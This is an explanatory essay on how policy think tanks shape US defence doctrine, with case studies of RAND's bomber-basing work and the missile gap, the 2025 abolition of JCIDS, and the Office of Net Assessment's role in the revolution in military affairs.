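# How policy think tanks turn speculative technology scenarios into official doctrine

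## Think tanks, doctrine and the problem of proving influence

A think tank is an organisation outside the executive branch of government that researches public policy and tries to inform or change it. The United States had about 1,835 of them in the mid-2010s, 397 in and around Washington, according to a University of Pennsylvania count that Little (2016) cites in *Think Tanks and Influence on US Foreign Policy*. Some of them study weapons and technologies that do not yet exist. They publish scenarios, which are worked-out stories of a possible future, and from time to time an idea from a scenario turns up in a national strategy, a budget, a law or an executive order. It may also enter military doctrine, the officially approved principles that guide how armed forces act. (Many writers use "doctrine" more loosely, for any settled official policy.)

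Scholars have argued for decades about how anyone could show that a think tank caused an idea to enter official doctrine. Official documents pass through many hands and seldom cite their sources. The same idea often circulates in several places at once, and most of the people who know what happened have a reason to claim credit or deny it. Little, a British Army colonel, studied three presidencies and found strong grounds for inferring influence, mostly through people who moved between think tanks and government, but not much proof.

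### Kinds of think tank

A contract research centre does most of its work for government agencies, which pay for it and usually choose the research question. RAND, founded in 1948, is the best-known example, and its early work on nuclear war shaped the defence debates of the 1950s. Parts of RAND are federally funded research centres, private non-profit bodies that work for a government sponsor under long-term contract.

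An independent institute relies mainly on private contributions, sometimes with government grants, and has more freedom to choose its subjects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, is one example.

An advocacy institute exists to advance a cause, and puts as much effort into marketing as into research. The Heritage Foundation's origin illustrates this. In 1971 Paul Weyrich, then working for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. It arrived days after the Senate had voted, as Rich (2009) recounts in *Policy Influence*. Weyrich and Edwin Feulner went on to build Heritage, which specialised in short briefing notes that reached Congress in time.

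Most definitions of a think tank exclude temporary commissions because they close once they have reported, but these commissions do much the same job with more official standing. *Think Tanks and the National Security Strategy Formulation Process* (Ranquet, 1997) describes a French example. In May 1993 the prime minister asked a commission of 20 senior officials and 4 independent experts, one of them the chairman of a leading foreign policy institute, to rethink French defence. The commission finished a 130-page white paper within nine months.

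These types overlap. The Hudson Institute began in 1961 as a government contractor similar to RAND and now campaigns openly for changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons. The type still matters when judging a claim about a future weapon, because it affects who chose the question and who gains if officials believe the answer.

### From strategy to contract

In theory, an idea passes through six stages on its way to American forces. The first is a strategy document. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy, and the Pentagon writes a narrower National Defense Strategy. The next stage is the operational concept, which describes how forces would fight in a given situation and is written before doctrine and budgets. AirSea Battle, for example, was a concept for fighting an opponent whose missiles keep ships and aircraft at a distance.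 Doctrine then turns accepted ideas into principles that officers learn and apply.

A requirement is the formal statement of what the forces need. *JCIDS Rewired* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that a requirement defines the problem and so determines what everyone later in the process will buy or build. Once Congress agrees, a budget line provides the money and a contract commits it to a supplier. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 supports $900.6 billion in national defence spending.

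In practice, ideas skip stages and go backwards. The requirement stage has also just changed. For decades, it was governed by the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which the services wrote long justifications for new programmes and layers of Joint Staff committees approved them. The Pentagon ordered the end of JCIDS in August 2025. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a November memo from the Office of the Secretary of War, as the department now styles it, sets out the replacement. A council of senior officers now ranks the military's "Key Operational Problems" each year, drawing on the National Defense Strategy and the Joint Warfighting Concept. In each budget cycle, a second board recommends money for the top problems from a reserve that budget officials hold back for the purpose. A new engineering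 office refines the problems with industry and runs experiments, and it "may draw upon external analysis as appropriate".

That phrase gives think tanks some room for influence, but they have a larger opportunity at the level of the Joint Staff. Anyone who persuades the Joint Staff that a problem belongs near the top of the ranked list has influenced lower-level spending decisions without naming a weapon.

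### Speculative capability claims

A capability claim is a statement that a technology can do, or will soon do, a particular thing. It is speculative when nobody has demonstrated that thing under the conditions that matter. A claim can be speculative in three ways, each of which needs a different check.

A speculative scenario may depend on technology that does not exist yet. Forecasts of superintelligence, AI far better than the best human experts in every field, are an example. Critics can only argue about trends and physical limits until somebody builds it or fails to. In other scenarios the technology exists but its effect is uncertain. Interceptors have hit missiles in tests, but analysts can only estimate how many missiles would get through in a real attack, and harder tests can improve the estimate. Finally, analysts may assume that an adversary has the technology, as many Americans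 did in the late 1950s when they feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The evidence for this kind of claim is secret intelligence that outside critics usually cannot see, so it is the easiest of the three to defend in public and the hardest to correct.

A single scenario can assume that a rival fields a weapon nobody has built and that the weapon works as its designers hope.

### Theories of how ideas enter policy

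The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly separate streams: problems that worry officials, proposals that specialists keep in circulation, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens, usually briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, then attach a proposal they have had for years to the problem of the moment. On this account, the supersonic transport brief failed because it missed its window, however good the analysis was. The account also implies that a proposal is often older than the problem it is meant to solve.

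Peter Haas emphasised the role of expertise in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. In his account, officials turn to these experts when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and the experts' shared beliefs then shape what the officials think their options are. The theory fits scientists who agree with one another better than it fits rival institutes with rival sponsors. It is also unclear what standard of evidence experts can share about future weapons that nobody has tested.

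A third account, the sociology of expectations, comes from sociologists of technology such as Harro van Lente. In this view, a forecast helps produce the future it describes. Engineers promise that a technology will do something, sponsors fund the work and start to treat the promise as a target, and falling short of the target then justifies more funding. The usual example is the chip industry, where firms came to plan their research around Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. A forecast may therefore come true partly because of the money it attracted, which makes it harder to judge the forecaster. The effect can be stronger in defence, because a programme begun in answer to an imagined enemy weapon may give the enemy a reason to build a real one.

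None of these theories was made for think tanks in particular, but the sociologist Thomas Medvetz developed one that was. Medvetz argues that think tanks draw on universities, government agencies, businesses and the media without accepting the full discipline of any of them. According to the abstract of *Hybrid intellectuals*, their experts describe their own role in the competing languages of the scholar, the policymaker, the entrepreneur and the journalist. This ambiguity gives them their power, because an analyst can speak as a scholar to a senator and as a Washington insider to a reporter without answering to peer reviewers or voters. Medvetz (2012) wrote that the resulting research tends to be simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific, and in an interview for On Think Tanks' *The Think Tank Scholar* compared the experts to rival witnesses in a trial, who cancel each other out. The comparison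 works less well for future weapons, because a new claim about a weapon may circulate for years before anyone has the money or the data to answer it.

### Four tests of influence

Four checks help to sort real influence from coincidence.

To have influenced a decision, a think tank must have published its work or briefed officials before they made up their minds. Timing alone proves very little, since many other reports precede any given decision.

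Distinctive wording, an unusual number or a peculiar structure from a think tank paper is good evidence of influence if it reappears in an official document, but a shared theme is not. Little notes that the Council on Foreign Relations' survey of likely crises for 2015 agreed in several places with that year's national security strategy, but this doesn't show whether the drafters had read the survey. Ranquet found echoes of three think tanks with opposed views in the 1994 strategy. Heritage wanted allies to carry more of the burden of world order, Brookings had published a plan for multinational security forces, and the libertarian Cato Institute warned against foreign entanglement. The drafters wrote that America could not police the world and yet must lead it, which is vague enough to match all three, so the resemblance is not evidence that any of them influenced the strategy.

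Ranquet adds that comparing publications with official text overstates the publications' role. They are by-products of a think tank's real work, which is talking to officials, placing people in jobs and running networks. A think tank may therefore have had influence without leaving any matching text.

The best evidence of influence is testimony from someone who drafted the document and remembers what they used. Such testimony is rare, and it can also suggest that outside work had little influence. Days after leaving government in 2009, Eliot Cohen wrote that officials spend their time on internal meetings, reports and emails, with very little left for "the buzz on the outside".

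Another check is whether the idea already existed inside government, in Congress or at a rival institute. Researchers skip this check most often, and it weakens claims of influence the most.

A think tank's own claim of credit passes none of these tests by itself. Donors want to see results, so think tanks have to report some. *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) draws on interviews with think tank staff around the world, none of whom claimed to have a measurement system that was useful across the board. Most think tanks count outputs and attention, such as publications, citations and followers, which are weak evidence of effect. It is hard, perhaps impossible, to isolate one actor's effect among many, a difficulty Bressan and Hoxtell call the attribution problem.

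The end of JCIDS shows how the tests work on a recent claim. On February 10, 2025, the Hudson Institute published *Required to Fail*, in which Patt and Greenwalt complained that JCIDS took more than 800 days to validate a requirement and urged the government to abolish it. In April the president signed an executive order requiring a review of JCIDS within 180 days (White House, 2025). The memo abolishing JCIDS followed on August 20. Sankar (2025) wrote that "Bill and Dan got results" in *Dropping the Bomb on JCIDS*, a column that Hudson posted on its website. Shyam Sankar is an executive at Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon, and had campaigned for such reforms for years.

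The timing and much of the substance fit. Patt and Greenwalt wanted the budget process to take over the useful functions of JCIDS, with a bigger role for the Joint Staff's analysts, and the new board does roughly that. But they wrote that abolition needed no extended study, whereas the president ordered a study. Sankar quotes nobody who drafted the memo.

The reforms also had other possible sources. Senator Roger Wicker introduced the US Senate's *FoRGED Act* (2024) on December 19, almost two months before the Hudson report. The bill would have ended the senior officers' power to validate requirements and created a joint board for requirements and spending. When Congress passed its defence law for 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* credited Wicker's bill for key reforms. *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025), from a second think tank, the America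 First Policy Institute, listed provisions of the same law that had been the focus of the institute's own work. Even abolishing JCIDS was an old idea. Patt and Greenwalt counted at least ten earlier attempts at reform, and Sankar's column quotes General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saying of JCIDS that "we're going to throw it away".

The report most likely gave a sharp argument and a memorable slogan to people already moving in its direction. That contribution is real but smaller than Sankar implies, though Patt and Greenwalt may have had more influence through conversations that left no public record.

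### When officials choose the think tank

Influence may run from officials to think tanks rather than the reverse. Levinson (2021), in *Think Tanks And American Interventionism*, argues that this is mostly the case in foreign policy. In this account, a president settles on a policy, meets resistance in Congress, and looks for outside experts who seem independent and can therefore make the case more believably than officials could.

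Levinson's evidence comes from White House archives. In 1965 James Conant, a former president of Harvard, offered to form a citizens' committee in support of Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam. The administration declined because the public and Congress were already on its side. By 1967 that support had weakened, and the White House worked closely with a new committee that included Conant. Three years later Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, needed help to defeat a Senate amendment that would have ended the war, and also wanted a conservative rival to Brookings. He chose AEI, then a minor institute. After the amendment failed, he organised a campaign to raise a $25 million endowment for AEI.

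This explanation accounts better than the others do for why think tanks that appear influential so often agree with the government of the day. It also weakens the timing test, since a report can come out before a policy is announced but after officials have privately decided on it. Only a record of what officials wanted before they met the think tank can settle the matter, and most such records from recent administrations are still closed.

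Levinson's cases concern wars, though, where presidents knew what they wanted and needed help winning support for it. With a future technology, officials may not know whether it will work or how close a rival is to building it. They may pick an analyst who suits them and still take a new number or date from that analyst. Levinson also allows that selection has lasting effects, because the chosen groups gain money, government jobs and political intelligence, and keep these advantages after their patron leaves office. A White House that picks an agreeable think tank therefore helps decide which institutes will have the staff and contacts when the next administration looks for ideas.

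## How threat estimates produced the missile gap

In 1951 the Air Staff, the headquarters planners of the US Air Force, asked RAND how American bombers would fare under atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues spent about two years on the study, which the Air Staff funded and which became RAND's best-known early work on nuclear war. The Air Force soon changed where it kept its planes. The study also gave Washington a way of thinking about surprise attack that made a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles look deadly. That lead, which politicians called the missile gap, did not exist.

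### An attack on paper

In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the part of the Air Force that would bomb the Soviet Union in a war. Its plan for 1956 relied on about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers. A B-47 could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but the main Soviet industrial targets were roughly twice that far from the nearest American base. In peacetime most of the B-47s would sit on about 30 airfields in the United States. When war broke out they would move to bases in places such as Britain and French Morocco and fight from there.

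*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared this plan with several alternatives. It judged each base by its distance from the targets, the best entry points through Soviet defences, supplies in the United States, and the airfields from which the Soviets could attack it. A base close to the Soviet Union saves fuel and tanker aircraft, but the Soviets can also bomb it easily. To weigh the savings against the risk, the analysts needed a model of a Soviet attack. Nobody knew what such an attack would look like, so they designed one themselves.

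The study set its scenario in 1956 and gave the Soviets 120 atomic bombs to use against the Strategic Air Command, or about four for each American base. It estimated how many Soviet planes would get past American fighters, which aircraft would be on the ground when they arrived, and how much damage each bomb would do. A 40-kiloton bomb, a little under three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases.

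Bomber survival depended mainly on warning. After a single mass raid at high altitude, only 15 to 25 of every 100 medium bombers would survive. If the crews had time to fly their planes away, more than 80 would. Many of the American bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that much warning, and most of the overseas bases could expect almost none.

The analysts then compared the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet targets under each basing plan. Keeping the bombers at home and refuelling them in the air avoided the danger overseas, but the campaign cost about 3.2 times as much as one in which the bombers landed to refuel. So Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases for refuelling, with a plane spending no more than two or three hours at a base close to Soviet territory. They also wanted SAC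 to get its planes off the American bases faster after a warning.

The figure of 120 bombs was a guess, and the analysts admitted having "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956", so they ran the comparison with lighter and heavier attacks. The plan to fight from overseas bases had a middling cost against 30 bombs, but against 120 it cost as much as relying on tankers. The results for the recommended plan hardly changed. This is a sound way to use a speculative threat, because the advice holds across a wide range of guesses.

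### What the Air Force changed

By early 1954 the Air Force had revised its plans so that some B-47 wings would stay in the United States and use overseas bases only as stops. Wohlstetter later wrote that the Air Force recalled many bombers and kept the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling, particularly on the way home from a strike.

The timing and substance of the Air Force's response are strong evidence of RAND's influence. RAND finished the study in 1953 and briefed it widely, and that September an Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the findings. The Air Force then moved in the direction RAND had recommended.

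The idea also had other sources. The Air Force already planned to fly its heavy bombers from home and stage them through overseas bases. Its Air Defense Command had studied the danger to the United States in February 1953. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the official plan shared many elements with theirs and was moving closer to it. RAND probably sped up a change that had already begun, and supplied the figures that justified it.

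### From bombers to missiles

The remedy depended on hours of warning, and a ballistic missile would give almost none. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman took a first look at an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which neither side yet had, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They concluded that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against ICBMs, and that the Soviets might have them by the end of the decade.

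A fuller RAND study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, followed in 1956. It predicted a Soviet ICBM in 1960 or 1961, in line with official intelligence. The analysts recommended some fifty measures, including more radar, faster reactions, spare airfields, and shelters for aircraft and crews, which together would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND declined to say whether the country needed more bombers. It held that matching the Russians plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence, because an unprotected force could be larger and better than the enemy's and still be useless after a surprise attack.

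*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) brought to the public the argument that deterrence depends on the weapons left after the enemy has struck. Most commentators had assumed that neither side would dare attack once both had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter wrote that a retaliating force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that may be in shelters.

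Wohlstetter disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the ten stood at separate points in very strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving was about one in a million. He also estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an enemy missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better.

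None of this required a count of the missiles the Soviets actually had. Wohlstetter was also sceptical about claims for future weapons. RAND colleagues had reviewed early promises about missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost all of them optimistic. The estimated price of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

Readers could easily take Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* as an argument for a bigger force. When Air Force Magazine presented the essay, its editors concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal", a conclusion RAND had refused to draw two years earlier.

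### The Gaither Report

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel of private citizens for a second opinion on warning systems and on protecting civilians from nuclear attack. Its first chairman was Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also chaired RAND's board. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, was a consultant. The panel widened its study to cover the whole strategic balance. It delivered a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on November 7, three months after the Soviets tested an ICBM and a month after they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

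The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs and that SAC would be almost completely vulnerable to them. Its remedies for SAC closely followed RAND's list of better warning, quicker reactions, dispersal and blast shelters. Gaither chaired the panel and RAND staff advised it, so this resemblance is good evidence of RAND's influence.

The panel differed from RAND on size. It wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spend about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters for civilians. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the report leaked within weeks, and the *Washington Post* covered it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

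### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

The panel's warning became a political issue once figures for Soviet missiles could be compared with American plans. The main official figures came from National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgments by the intelligence agencies in which any agency could dissent in a footnote. The estimates were secret, but officials described them to Congress, and the press received leaks.

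In August 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published a year-by-year forecast predicting that the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963. The table compares his figures with official ones from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and from the declassified histories that Bird and Bird collected for the CIA in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Wohlstetter also criticized Alsop, but for thinking that a surprise attack on American bases would be almost impossibly difficult and for overstating the number of bases by a factor of more than ten.

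| Date of forecast | Source | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | 500 | – |
| August 1958 | Alsop (press) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
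| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | – |
| **Launchers actually deployed** | | **4** | **91** |

The December 1957 forecast and Alsop's were for missiles, while forecasts from 1960 onwards were for missiles on launchers. The 1957 estimators thought the Soviets could reach 500 missiles at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

American radars tracked Soviet test flights and U-2 spy planes photographed the test range, so analysts could work out how far the missile could fly and the likely weight of its warhead. But they knew almost nothing about how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the estimating process, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

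The estimators reasoned from what the Soviets could do. Tests had shown that the missile worked, and the estimators took for granted that Soviet leaders would want it because it would cancel out America's lead in bombers. They estimated how many missiles the factories could produce and assumed that launch sites would keep pace. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, CIA analysts whose secret history Bird and Bird reprint, found that the low end of the February 1960 range came from the capacity of one plant and the high end from two. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, analysts spent virtually all their effort on capabilities and usually relied on assumptions about Soviet strategy.

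That assumption was wrong, because sometime in 1958 the Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, and to wait for better models. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. Crews could not keep its supercooled fuel in the missile for long, and each site needed a huge amount of equipment.

Some evidence suggested that the estimates were too high. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected the Soviets to fly 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By late August the Soviets had flown 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them.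 A working group then examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

The Air Force correctly replied that spy planes had not yet covered most of the Soviet Union. The CIA also refused to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that there were no missiles. As long as both held these positions, only photographs of nearly all the possible sites could have refuted the forecasts.

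In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates would now be based on what the Soviets would probably do, rather than on what they could do. Critics accused the administration of changing the method to hide the danger. The change was sensible, but it did not help much, because the estimators were still working from factory output. Their "probable" figure for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

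The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by bragging that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted a Soviet claim that mass production had begun.

Self-interest also shaped the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, usually gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But self-interest explains less than critics often suggest. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 fell within the range the other agencies accepted, and its large dissent concerned later years. In August 1960 even the Army and Navy forecast about twelve times too many Soviet missiles. All the services were working from the same thin evidence, though they disagreed about how far to project from it.

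### What the satellites found

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. In August, the American satellite program Corona returned its first usable film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. Corona's pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but over the next year they covered enough ground to show that many suspected missile sites were something else or were barely under construction.

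Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the West, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs. In June the Air Force still insisted that the Soviets already had at least 120 launchers. By early September the experts' panel had seen the new photographs and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launchers. On September 21 the agencies lowered their joint estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

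Most RAND analysts could not have made this correction, because seeing the satellite photographs required special clearances beyond the top secret ones that RAND staff held. One exception was Arthur Raymond, RAND's director of research, who sat on the panel that saw the photographs. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that his colleagues reacted with disbelief in autumn 1961 to news that the gap favoured America.

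Wohlstetter had described how other people's analyses went wrong because of facts they didn't know. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett doubted that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile, and a secret American advance proved him wrong. By 1960 RAND's own analysis had a similar problem. Its 1956 study cautiously credited the Soviets with no more than official intelligence estimates allowed, but those estimates were too high. The study also noted that earlier estimates had understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons, which gave readers a reason to doubt any lower figure.

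### What the scare paid for

While the dispute continued, the United States was already responding. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. It also arranged to station medium-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. Wohlstetter thought this a poor response because the missiles would be within easy reach of a Soviet first strike, and he attributed it to the habit of matching a rocket with a rocket.

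Senator John F. Kennedy also used the gap in the 1960 election, saying on television that October that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Wohlstetter was among those who sent him advice, and *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) reprints comments on the missile gap from about 1960. The administration's defenders mostly accepted that a gap was coming but, as Licklider (1970) explained in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, denied that it would create a "deterrence gap", because America had too many bombers, of too many kinds, for one attack to destroy them all. Licklider thought the question of deterrence, which Wohlstetter had also raised, was more relevant, but the dispute over missile numbers displaced it.

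Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. In March 1961 Kennedy nonetheless asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. By then several RAND staff had joined the Pentagon, including Henry Rowen, who had co-written the bomber study.

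Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. It is hard to say how many of the new missiles America would have built anyway. Minuteman and Polaris were under way before the 1960 election, and both were easier to protect than bombers, so Wohlstetter's argument supported them however many missiles the Soviets had. The false estimates did more to justify building them quickly and in large numbers than to justify building them at all.

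### Two defences of the forecasters

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz of the CIA reviewed the episode so that the agency's director would have an account for the incoming Nixon administration. Stoertz conceded that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 were far too high, but maintained that they only contributed to the crisis and "did not cause it". He blamed the shock of the Soviet tests and space flights, and the public's habit of comparing forecasts of Soviet missiles with American plans. The CIA made no such comparisons and did not publish its estimates.

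Stoertz is partly right. Sputnik would have frightened Americans without any estimate, and the Gaither panel finished its work a month before the forecast of 500 missiles. But he was defending his employer, and he acknowledged that both sides of the argument drew on the estimates in public. The claim that America would soon be behind by a particular margin needed an official number. Bird and Bird place more of the blame on the Air Force, in a volume that the CIA published. The CIA gained from the affair, because its success in correcting the estimates helped it win a larger role in military intelligence, which the armed services had tried to keep for themselves.

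By the 1970s many critics of defence spending cited the missile gap as proof that Washington habitually exaggerated Soviet strength and so drove the arms race. Wohlstetter responded in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) by checking the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962. In 42 of 51 cases the Soviets eventually deployed more than the top of the forecast range. Zarate and Sokolski reprint a 1976 essay on the same theme, and Zarate's introduction quotes the military historian Michael Howard, who thought Wohlstetter had demolished the claim that Soviet weapons policy simply reacted to American threats.

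The count is strong evidence against a permanent bias towards exaggeration, but it doesn't excuse the earlier forecasts, because it begins after satellites had corrected them. It also covers only numbers of weapons, and a forecaster can underestimate those while overestimating what each weapon can do. In both periods, the estimators didn't know how many missiles the Soviet leaders intended to build. In the late 1950s they could not see that the leaders had chosen to build very few. In the mid-1960s satellites gave them a good count of the silos under construction, but they still had to guess how many more the leaders would order, and they guessed too low.

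## Who pays for think tank work on future war

Government agencies and donors pay for most American research on future war. Agencies buy studies for their own use, as the Air Staff did when it asked RAND about bomber bases. Donors, including arms companies, foreign governments and foundations, give money to think tanks whose work they find useful or want to encourage. Foundations have also become important backers of work on AI risk. A government contract usually names a question and a product, so a historian can sometimes trace an idea from the payment to the weapon, but often the only record of a donation is the donor's name on a list.

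### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment was a Pentagon unit that compared American military power with that of rivals over the long term. It opened in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, a former RAND strategist, who ran it until 2015. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to Krepinevich's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*. Marshall sent its findings straight to senior leaders so that the rest of the department could not block or weaken them.

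With so few staff, the office bought research from outside. One supplier was the Dupuy Institute, a small organisation that studies the history of combat. The institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) lists its contracts for Marshall, including a 2003 study of Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine. Another study tried to measure the value of situational awareness, a force's knowledge of where friends and enemies are. Marshall built a loyal following over his 42 years in charge. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) reports that former colleagues called themselves members of "St. Andrew's Prep".

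Marshall's office owned no bombers, ships or tanks, so it had less reason than the armed services to want particular conclusions about them. But Marshall had his own theories and could pay people to develop them.

### The revolution in military affairs

One of those theories came from Soviet officers. In the 1970s the United States was developing sensors and guided weapons that could find and destroy tanks far behind the front. The officers expected these to combine into a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that spots targets over a wide area and quickly hits them from long range. In a foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), Marshall recalls that the idea worried Moscow, and that his office wanted America to invest more in such systems to increase that worry. In the mid-1980s Wohlstetter and Fred Iklé led a commission on long-term strategy. A working group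 that Marshall co-chaired advised the commission to expect major changes in warfare within twenty years.

By the end of 1990 Marshall wanted a closer study of how war might change. He gave the job to Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army lieutenant colonel on his staff, and asked whether the Soviet theorists were right. Marshall, the client, already suspected that they were when he chose the question and the author, though this doesn't make the answer wrong.

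Krepinevich finished a first assessment in July 1992. He defined a military-technical revolution as a change in the character of war that happens when new technology, built into military systems, combines with new operational concepts and forms of organisation. In 1940, for example, France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the Germans had worked out a new way to use them together. Krepinevich thought the United States was roughly where armies had been in the early 1920s, with another ten or twenty years of change ahead.

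He expected future battles to be fought between "hiders" and "finders". A side that could see the enemy while staying hidden would strike from a distance and avoid close combat. Tanks, manned aircraft and large warships would matter less, and new equipment would tend to trade armour for mobility. The main recent evidence, the Gulf War of 1991, was mixed. The Americans had won overwhelmingly, but they had needed nearly six months to link their systems and had struggled to hit Iraq's mobile Scud missiles.

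Krepinevich wrote that his suggestions "must be very tentative". He expected enemies to hide, dig tunnels and "hug" American forces to draw them into close combat, so he thought armoured vehicles would still be useful. He also advised against replacing the existing force quickly, partly because technology was changing so fast that a new high-tech force would soon need replacing too. In the foreword, Marshall suggested war games, field exercises and small purchases of new equipment for experimental units.

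Marshall designed the study to spread the idea as well as to test it. It used very little classified information and drew on many panels of officials and outside experts, because he hoped they would come away with a shared vocabulary. In April 1994 his office helped the Army War College hold a conference on the "Revolution in Military Affairs", and the college's Strategic Studies Institute published papers from it. That phrase, also Soviet in origin, replaced "military-technical revolution" because some readers had thought the earlier term was only about technology.

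In 1995 Krepinevich turned a group that analysed defence budgets into the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank that made the revolution one of its main subjects. CSBA now takes credit for helping to institutionalise the idea among defence planners. Its income came from foundations, companies, individuals and government contracts, and it stayed close to Marshall's office. The Pentagon has released CSBA's *Strategy for Staying Ahead* (1999) as a Net Assessment document, which suggests that the office commissioned or at least used it. The paper considered how to preserve American military dominance, assuming that defence would get about as much money and as many people as in the 1990s. CSBA therefore wanted the Pentagon to spend its money differently, not simply to get a bigger budget.

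By the late 1990s similar ideas were in official plans. In *Joint Vision 2010*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected American forces to win through superior information. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, promised a lighter force that could put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. Officials called the change "transformation". RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned history, traces the thinking behind transformation to the revolution in military affairs, an idea it attributes to Marshall's office.

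The timing and wording fit that account, but the ideas had other sources too. The Army had needed six months to build up its forces before the Gulf War, and in 1999 it sat out the air campaign over Kosovo, which left its leaders afraid of becoming irrelevant. That experience explains why the Army wanted lighter vehicles, and the revolution in military affairs gave it a reason to think they would survive. A Navy admiral, Arthur Cebrowski, was promoting "network-centric warfare", a closely related idea. Simpson (2005), in *Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments*, used interviews with senior officers and CSBA staff to study the think tank's part in transformation, and concluded that think tanks can help conceive such a change but need officials to adopt it.

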